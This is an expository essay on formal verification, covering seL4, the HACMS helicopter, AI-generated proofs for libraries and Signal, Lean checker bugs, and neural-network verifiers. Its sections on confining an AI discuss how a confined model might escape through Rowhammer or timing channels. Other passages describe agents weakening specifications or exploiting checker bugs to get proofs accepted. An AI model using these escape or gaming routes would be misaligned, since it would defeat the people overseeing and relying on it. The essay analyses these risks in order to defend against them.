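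The processor runs a binary, the list of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the C code. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and surely has bugs. Instead of verifying the compiler, the seL4 researchers used automatic tools to prove that the particular binary it produced behaves as the C proof assumes. On processors for which this check exists, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base.

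### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The foundation looks after the kernel, and its main assumptions are these:

- The hardware works as the system model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, written by hand for the processor, are correct. So are the instructions that manage caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data.
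- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into a correct starting state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, the system model includes every route by which information can travel. The foundation states plainly that it does not.

Users also have to configure the system correctly. A drone's software may involve tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and seL4 will enforce a policy even if it gives the camera access to the autopilot. Klein and colleagues generated these settings automatically from a diagram of the system, along with proofs that the settings match the diagram. They also proved that a detailed model of the program that applies the settings at start-up is correct, but they did not prove this for the program's actual code.

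The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, and a fault fixed in 2026 supports that advice. The foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fix for a cache-management fault on older Arm processors that let a program with enough permissions crash the entire system. The fault affected every earlier version, including verified ones. Klein and colleagues had listed cache management as an assumption in 2009, so their theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true, but one of its assumptions was false for those systems. The same release fixed a worse fault in an unverified version for Intel-type processors. For the next release, the developers audited the code that the proofs leave out, and in *seL4 News* the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. The short list of assumptions gave the auditors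 a small area to search, but they did not find the cache fault, which had been there from the start, until 2026.

### Rowhammer

Some assumptions fail because of physics rather than faulty code, which can be repaired. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same rows hundreds of thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. This is Rowhammer, the attack that Yudkowsky and Soares used as their example of a proof failing in the physical world.

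Suppose the kernel has given an attacker's program block 5 of the memory and recorded this in a table as binary 0101. The table entry happens to lie in a neighbouring row, and when the program reads its own memory over and over, the entry's first digit flips. The entry is now 1101, or 13. Block 13 may belong to another program or to the kernel, and the processor will let the attacker write to it.

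The integrity theorem rules out this outcome, and it remains true because its system model assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. The attacker only read memory, and the specification allows every instruction that the program and the kernel executed. Heiser says that when hardware misbehaves in this way, "all bets are off". Engineers can choose memory that corrects single flipped bits or refreshes threatened rows sooner, but they have to test it to find out how well it resists.

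### Timing channels

Programs can also leak information through timing. Two programs that take turns on a processor may share its cache. The first can fill the cache with its own data, wait for the second to run, and then time how long it takes to read each piece of data again. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the second program used, and these may depend on a secret key. Two programs can also use the cache to communicate deliberately. If one can signal one bit to the other every 10 milliseconds, it can send a 256-bit key in under three seconds. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing leaks because its system model does not include how long operations take.

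Researchers have built a defence for seL4 called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own share of the cache, clears whatever the programs must still share when it switches between them, and makes every switch take the same amount of time. Proving that this works requires tracking which memory addresses the kernel accesses. The older proofs didn't need to do this because they were only about the kernel's results, which can be the same in two versions that access different addresses. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to show that the C code stays within the permitted addresses, given that the more abstract version of the kernel does. The work was still unfinished in June 2026, when Sison (2026) discussed the remaining obstacles in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

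### Rebuilding the helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. One team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA also paid professional attackers to break into both. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the attackers had six weeks for each round, with access to the source code and all the documents.

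At first, the attackers easily took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the helicopter was compromised in less than an hour. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

The helicopter has a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, and a flight computer, which flies the aircraft. Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not specialists in formal methods, rebuilt both computers in stages.

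| Part | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's operating system | Linux | seL4, with Linux confined to a compartment |
| Communication and mission software | 87,000 lines of C++ | Partly new code in Ivory |
| Camera software | Unverified, alongside everything else | Unverified, inside the Linux compartment |
| Flight computer's operating system | A simple repeating loop | VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof |
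| Flight control software | 20,000 lines of C | New outer control loops in Ivory |

Ivory is a programming language that rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, but a program written in it can still do the wrong thing. The engineers accepted the unverified VxWorks because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. They first put the old software, unchanged, into a single compartment on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. Security improved when they divided the software into parts and limited what each part could send to the others.

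In the second round on both aircraft, the attackers received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already hacked the camera. After six weeks they had not escaped the compartment or disturbed the flight. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside the compartment in flight, and destroyed the camera application without affecting the controls. In February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer in flight, and the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

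### What the attackers did not test

Cofer and colleagues, who built the system, wrote that the attackers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts. The attackers' report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises the work highly but adds that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. A ground vehicle in the same programme could be made to hit obstacles because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could brake. Some engineers also misunderstood what a tool guaranteed and believed their system was safer than it was.

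DARPA excluded other dangers from the start. It did not allow the attackers to tamper with the hardware or require the defenders to withstand radio jamming. It also excluded many aspects of communications security, an area where Draper Laboratory found weaknesses in the final vehicles. Under the security requirements, anyone with a legitimate operator's credentials counted as legitimate, even if they ordered the helicopter to crash.

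HACMS also had no control group. The engineers changed the kernel, the programming language and the layout of the software, and nobody rebuilt the helicopter with the same compartments on an unverified microkernel. That version might have survived the same six weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole method but weaker evidence for the proof in particular. The proof gives a reason to expect the compartments to hold against attacks that nobody tried, as long as its assumptions are true. The attackers tested some of those assumptions, which the proof could not do.

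A verified kernel of about 10,000 lines protected a much larger unverified system, including a whole copy of Linux. But the rule that only genuine commands reach the flight computer also depends on the program that checks each command's encryption, and the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the helicopter's safety remained informal. Klein and colleagues say that the method suits systems in which compartments and a few small trusted programs can enforce the rule. It helps much less if safety depends on many large programs all behaving correctly. The British research agency ARIA later cited the results in support of a far more ambitious programme.

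### seL4 today

Heiser reports that seL4 runs in national security systems, in an aircraft communication system and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, starting with a model launched in 2024. At a hacking conference in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. But adoption has been slow, because the kernel comes without a file system, network software or drivers, and because few engineers know how to build on it. Several ready-made systems based on seL4 now supply the missing software.

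The proofs have grown to more than a million lines, and they have to change whenever the kernel does. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, proved integrity for 64-bit Arm processors in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. Another version of seL4 can limit how much processor time each program gets, so a designer can stop a busy network driver from delaying the brakes. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof of that version for RISC-V processors in June 2026, and work on the proof exposed some of the faults that the July release fixed. None of these proofs yet covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once. Proofcraft is working on an arrangement that gives each core its own copy of seL4.

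### Confining an AI

seL4 is designed to confine programs that nobody has verified, and its theorems hold for every program that could run on it. A proof about this 10,000-line kernel can therefore bear on an AI system with billions of parameters. The engineers needed no specification of the camera software, and they would need none for a neural network in the same compartment. However capable the network became, it could not write to the autopilot's memory by any means that the system model includes.

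A very capable AI would have more reason than most attackers to look for attacks that the proofs don't cover. Rowhammer and timing channels are two known examples. Large AI models also run on many processor cores and on graphics chips that read and write memory directly, so today's proofs would cover only part of such a machine. Some gaps are more serious than others. At 100 bits per second, a timing channel could leak a password almost at once, but it would need about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of the model's weights.

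Confinement also doesn't prevent harm from the messages an AI is allowed to send. The hacked camera software could still report a clear path where there was a hill, so the mission software had to check what it received. A false picture can be compared with a map, but an AI's output is harder to check because people want it for things they can't easily produce themselves. Even if seL4 enforces its policy perfectly, the AI it confines can still cause harm by recommending a dangerous drug or writing a program with a hidden flaw, if someone acts on the recommendation or uses the program.

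## Proofs written by AI about ordinary software

A kernel cannot stop a program with a hidden flaw from doing harm within its permissions, but people can also prove properties of the program itself. They have rarely done so for ordinary software, because proofs like seL4's took years of expert work. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced that Claude had proved properties of parts of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI systems that easily find and exploit software bugs.

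### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A library is code that other programs use, for example to unpack a compressed file. Libraries often fail on malformed input, and an attacker can sometimes use such a failure to take control of the machine. In fuzz testing, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and records every crash. Google does this for open-source software through its OSS-Fuzz project. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that all 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz. To fuzz a library, programmers write small test programs that pass a block of bytes to some part of it.

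A library that reads messages might treat the first byte of each message as a number n and copy the next n bytes into a space with room for 100. If it doesn't check n first, any value from 101 to 255 makes it write past the end. More than half of all random messages trigger this bug, so a fuzzer finds it at once.

Now suppose the bug affects only messages that begin with one particular eight-byte sequence. A random message has about one chance in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of beginning that way, so at 100,000 messages a second, blind guessing would take nearly six million years on average. Real fuzzers do much better, because they keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and try variations of it. But they can't try every input, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

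The study turned each fuzz test into a theorem of this form:

for every input x under 64 MB, the test program exits normally when it runs on x.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if something the programmers expect to be true is false. Claude proved 239 such theorems, one for each test.

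A proof covers all inputs with one argument instead of checking them one by one. In the message example, let i be the number of bytes copied so far. The copying stops when i reaches n, so each new byte goes to a position below n. If the library has already rejected every message with n above 100, that position is always inside the space, whatever the message contains. If the library doesn't make this check, the proof fails at the step that requires n to be at most 100, and that step points to the bug.

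OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude, while working on the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test of a compression library might compress x, decompress the result and assert that the output equals x. A proof that the assertion never fails shows that the library returns every file under 64 MB intact. Without such an assertion, the theorem could hold even if the library returned nonsense every time. In one case, Claude went beyond fuzz tests and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

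The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, roughly 900 times the length of seL4's original proof. According to OpenNET, a binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to write or read that much, because AI writes the proofs and Rocq checks them. But the length matters for maintenance, because when a library's developers change the code, the old theorem does not cover the new binary, and somebody has to pay for an AI to repair the proof.

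### Proving the machine code

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, although the programmers wrote their libraries in languages such as C. The seL4 researchers had instead proved the C code correct first and then connected it to the binary. Researchers who start from the binary don't need to trust the compiler or describe the C language mathematically, which is a large task. They need only a description of the processor, with a rule for each instruction. For example, the rule for adding a and b on a 64-bit RISC-V processor puts (a + b) mod 2⁶⁴ into a chosen register, one of the processor's small storage slots. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives similar reasons for working on binaries, and adds that one processor description covers programs from many compilers and languages.

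However, each theorem applies to only one binary. Most phones use Arm processors and most servers use x86 processors, and a compiler produces different instructions for these from the same source code. The fixes Claude prepared should help there too, but the proofs don't carry over automatically. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed variable can hold, and a compiler may translate these in any way. A program that contains such an operation might be harmless on RISC-V but crash on x86.

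A proof about the source code can catch this problem. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove 22 theorems about the C code of a decompression library. The work exposed undefined behaviour in how one part of the library handles empty input. People controlled the specifications, while the agents wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The process was still laborious, and the main decoding function took 1,595 agent sessions. To apply these theorems to a binary, users have to trust their compiler or use a verified one such as CompCert.

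Leip's group has begun working on x86, which is harder to describe than RISC-V but much more common. In October 2026 it published a machine-checked proof about a whole x86 program running on Linux.

Each of Claude's theorems also covers only the functions that one test calls, in the order the test calls them, so an application that uses the same library differently gets no guarantee. The theorems don't cover use by several threads (tasks that run at the same time and share memory), which is where Remote Agent's deadlock arose. A proof that a program exits normally also doesn't rule out wrong behaviour that causes neither a crash nor a failed assertion, such as a backdoor. In 2024 a programmer discovered one that somebody had hidden in liblzma, the library that Shlyakhtun and colleagues later studied. It would have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux servers while the library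 went on decompressing files as usual.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but gains little confidence from hearing that somebody has "formally verified" a system, because people mean very different things by the phrase.

### Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs of much stronger properties of a single app, Signal, whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how DeepMind's AI agents verified the protocol's core protections down to the machine instructions for Arm processors.

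Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties. Handshake secrecy means an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two phones agree on when they first connect, and authentication means each phone is really communicating with the other. Forward secrecy and post-compromise security limit the damage if someone steals a key later.

A simplified version of Signal's method shows how the last two work. After each message, both phones replace the current key k with H(k) and delete k, where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies the current key can't work out earlier ones, so old messages stay secret, which is called forward secrecy. But the thief can apply H as often as the phones do and read everything that follows. To prevent this, the phones regularly agree on a fresh random secret r and use H(k, r) as the next key. A thief who doesn't know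 r can't compute that key, so the conversation becomes private again, which is called post-compromise security. A programmer could break these protections by keeping old keys or reusing r without making the app crash.

Chaudhuri and colleagues gave two types of proof. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption can't be broken and show that an attacker can't get around it by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages. Computational proofs treat the attacker as a program with limited time and bound its chance of success, usually by a reduction like Rabin's. Cryptographers had long written both types of proof about protocols on paper, but the DeepMind proofs were the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

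The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities, according to the press account quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The researchers also ran their system on older versions of Signal whose flaws the developers had since fixed. It identified those flaws and showed that the old versions could not pass verification. This is useful evidence about the specification, because the old versions would also have passed if it had been too weak to exclude the known flaws.

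A commenter on Schneier's post asked who would read more than six million lines of Lean. Lean can check most of them, but people have to read the specifications and the description of the Arm processor, about 26,000 lines in total. That is 0.4% of the total, but more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification, and a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the theorems worthless. DeepMind says its experts reviewed every specification and its agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

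EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the binary was a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole library. The phone is also part of the trusted base, since an attacker who controls its operating system can read messages off the screen without breaking any encryption.

| | seL4 (2009) | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
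|---|---|---|---|
| What they proved | The kernel does what its specification says | 239 tests exit normally | Four security properties of Signal |
| Code | C | RISC-V binaries | An Arm binary |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| Origin of the specification | Researchers wrote it | Software converted existing fuzz tests | AI models drafted it and experts reviewed it |

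### When proofs are cheap

The two AI projects differ most in where their specifications came from. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because the fuzz tests already existed, and "exits normally" means the same thing for every program. DeepMind's specification describes one program in much more detail, and writing it required experts who understand Signal. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work.

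*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) divides this work into two questions: whether the system model matches the code, and whether the specification matches what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both, but their examples support their argument.

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a Claude model to describe some of the company's software in Lean, and with a few short prompts got 16 sets of changes fixing bugs. The exercise found real bugs, but a proof about such a description applies to the actual program only if the description is accurate. In a test called SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method by which several computers agree on a shared record. Claude returned roughly the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every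 check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided this problem by working on binaries, because the processor's rules apply directly to the instructions.

The second question is harder to avoid. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system received the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). Its translation declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim has no cases to cover, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A security theorem can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that the attacker never sends a malformed message.

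An AI can also satisfy the specification and defeat its purpose. Suppose a coding agent has to make a database faster. Saving data to disk is slow, so the agent drops that requirement and keeps everything in the computer's working memory. The database is now very fast, and loses everything when the power fails. The obvious specification doesn't prevent this:

if the database has confirmed that it stored value v under name k, and nobody has changed k since, then reading k returns v.

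The agent can prove this for its new version if the system model contains no power cuts. To catch the change, the specification has to add "even if the computer lost power and restarted in between", and the system model has to include restarts that erase the memory but not the disk. The theorem is then false for the agent's version, so no proof exists. A database that never confirms anything would still satisfy this specification, so the specification also has to require the database to confirm every valid request while the disk has space and the power stays on. Any proof also relies on the bridging assumption that data is safely on the disk when the disk reports having saved it. Some disks report this while the data is still in their own temporary memory.

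Database engineers would think of power cuts, which they have dealt with for decades, and they call the missing property durability. People who specify a new kind of program have no such experience, and they can't safely leave the specification to the agent that has to write the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. DeepMind's system guards against this by accepting a proof only if Lean checks it against the specification that people have approved.

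People can also test a specification by asking for an example that meets all its conditions, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5. They can also try it on programs with known bugs, as DeepMind did with old versions of Signal. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the system model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, so fuzzing is still useful after a proof is written. Having another AI review the specification helps, but not enough. In one study Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

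AI lets people use machine-checked proofs for far more programs, but their specifications are no less likely to be incomplete unless people spend some of the time they save working on the specifications.

### Checking a proof that an AI wrote

Mathematicians have run into the same problem with theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) explains what readers should check before they believe such a result.

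Readers should first check that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

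Some formal statements take a long time to check. Another company's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem known for its very long proof, in Lean. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning is much weaker for software, where a careless specification is often easier to satisfy than the intended one.

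Readers also have to run the code themselves. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not assumed anything it was supposed to prove. It also reports that a program called a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that people maintain.

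All these checks depend on Lean's kernel, the part of the program that decides whether each step of a proof is valid. (It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) A kernel is unsound if it accepts a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to make all the checks unreliable, because it can be used to prove any other statement. For example, anyone who can prove 0 = 1 can multiply both sides by any number to prove that the number equals 0.

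In the summer of 2026, people found several such bugs with the help of AI. The release notes of Lean (2026) for July 22 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was not very serious, because only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat.

A worse bug followed within days. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes a report in which Lean's developers explain that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported the bug on July 28. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

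The bug concerned the way Lean defines new types. People often define one type in terms of another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. A definition can also have a parameter that it never uses. When a definition combined these two features, the kernel failed to check the value given for the unused parameter, so a proof could put nonsense there and later use it as if it were valid. The repair makes the kernel check those values too. According to Lean, the bug could be exploited even when people used the comparator.

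A second checker, written independently by other programmers, is a natural safeguard. If each of two checkers accepted one accidental mistake in 10,000 and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100 million. This calculation fails for a prover that deliberately looks for faults. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could use that bug to get past Lean and a different bug, which nanoda's developers had only just fixed, to get past nanoda. The Lean project later described another bug where nanoda and Lean's own kernel accepted the same false proof.

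Faults outside the kernel also matter. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. While trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company had found a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text.

These bugs give little reason to doubt an honest proof, because they involve strange constructions that hardly anyone would write by accident. After each repair, people can also recheck every old proof with the new kernel, whereas they can't easily recheck a human expert's past judgements. The risk is greater when an AI is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, because a bug in the checker may be easier to find than a proof. A sensible precaution is to run such proofs through several checkers and ask for a plain explanation of the main idea, as mathematicians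 already do.

### Work from an AI that nobody trusts

One benefit of this work for AI safety is more secure infrastructure. AI developers keep their models on ordinary computers, where an intruder or a model trying to escape its restrictions could use the same bugs as any other attacker. Cheap proofs could also cover the unverified drivers and network software that run on a kernel such as seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names three obstacles: missing tools, high costs and organisations that don't adopt verified code. AI reduces the costs and can probably help build the tools. It has less effect on whether organisations adopt the code. For example, a company that never updates its copy of libexpat doesn't benefit from Claude's fix.

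Proofs also let people use work from an AI they don't trust. Suppose the AI writes a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the result is always in order and contains the same items as the original. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the program sorts correctly even if the AI was dishonest or incompetent, as long as the checker is sound and the computer works. Checking the proof is much easier than searching the code for sabotage that a very capable system might have disguised.

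A proof still guarantees only what the specification states. A program proved to sort a list correctly could also send a copy of it to a stranger. Proofs about binaries can prevent this, because a program can normally reach the network only through a request to the operating system. The specification can therefore allow only requests to read the input and write the output. The program might still leak information through the time it takes to run, as programs on seL4 can, unless the system model includes timing.

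Many of the tasks that people want to give to advanced AI have no formal specification. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a research plan wise or medical advice sound, and an AI that writes flawless code when a checker verifies it may still give harmful advice. Its valid proofs are not evidence of good intentions, because if the checker rejects every faulty program, an AI that would sabotage its users if it could will submit correct programs, just as an AI that wants to help them will.

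## Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about the programs an AI writes don't show how the AI itself will behave. That requires proofs about the trained network. These can start from an exact description, because a trained network is a fixed calculation. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this layer after layer. But the number of cases a proof has to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

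### A network with two units

A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

The specification is that y never exceeds 3. The proof attempt that takes the least computation uses interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification. The sum a + b reaches 2 only if b is 1, and a − b reaches 2 only if b is −1, so they cannot both be 2, but interval arithmetic does not account for b being the same number in both.

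Splitting the problem by the signs of a + b and a − b removes the ReLUs and gives a proof.

| a + b | a − b | y equals | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2a | 2 |
| 0 or more | negative | a + b | 2 |
| negative | 0 or more | a − b | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 when a is 1. But a network with n such units can have 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such question would also give a fast way to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

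Better bounds can often make the splitting unnecessary. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) equals z/2 plus some amount between 0 and 1. The two units therefore add up to (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 plus two such amounts. The b cancels, leaving a plus at most 2, so y is at most 3, as the specification requires. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents this technique, which uses shapes called zonotopes, as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic.

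Proving that y never exceeds 2.5 still requires splitting into cases, but three are enough. If a + b is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second at most 2, so the sign of a − b doesn't need to be checked. The best current tools work this way, first calculating bounds that take little computation and then splitting only where those bounds are too loose.

### Collision warnings for drones

Katz and colleagues tried their method, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was too large for certified aircraft computers. Engineers had therefore trained 45 small networks, less than 3 MB in total, to approximate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five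 pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. Reluplex searches for any input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily letting the values at a ReLU break the ReLU rule, then repairing them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

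| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
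| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation was a real fault, an input for which the network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed for 35 of the 36 networks checked. The developers decided this specification was too strict, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

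These are all local results about scores. They don't show that two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move.

### Larger networks

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, within 116 seconds each. These included those that Reluplex had failed to settle. Better hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

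The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as a collision-avoidance network. The specification was local robustness, which for an image x and a small number ε means:

for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The competition included 18 robustness questions about VGG16. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 pixel values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved robustness in every case. This was easier than the network's number of weights suggests, because a small enough change to an image leaves most units on the same side of zero, so the tool has few units to split into separate cases.

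Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The two image-classifying transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 weights, and the questions allowed each pixel value to change by only one step out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it is hard to know whether they are correct because the people who set the questions had removed the cases with known counterexamples. A wrong answer of "proved" would therefore probably go undetected. On other questions, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as wrong, and even α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

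These verifiers don't have to produce a proof that a separate program can check, although the organisers hope to require this eventually. The trusted base therefore includes the verifier itself, which is much larger than the kernel of a proof assistant.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It labels 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images, the label is correct and proven to stay the same if each pixel value changes by up to two steps. A network with the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, labels only 57.2% correctly, and its labels are proven to withstand those larger changes for 35.5%.

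Verifiers also find faults. In 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45. This difficulty probably helps explain why the researchers who studied cars and landing aircraft measured their perception networks' errors instead of proving limits on them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for certifying that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, keeps predicting the same next word when the numbers that represent its prompt change slightly. For one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But it multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a smaller factor, it certified 54%, but attacks changed the output in some certified cases. The larger factor eliminated these failures in the tests, which is useful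 evidence but not a proof.

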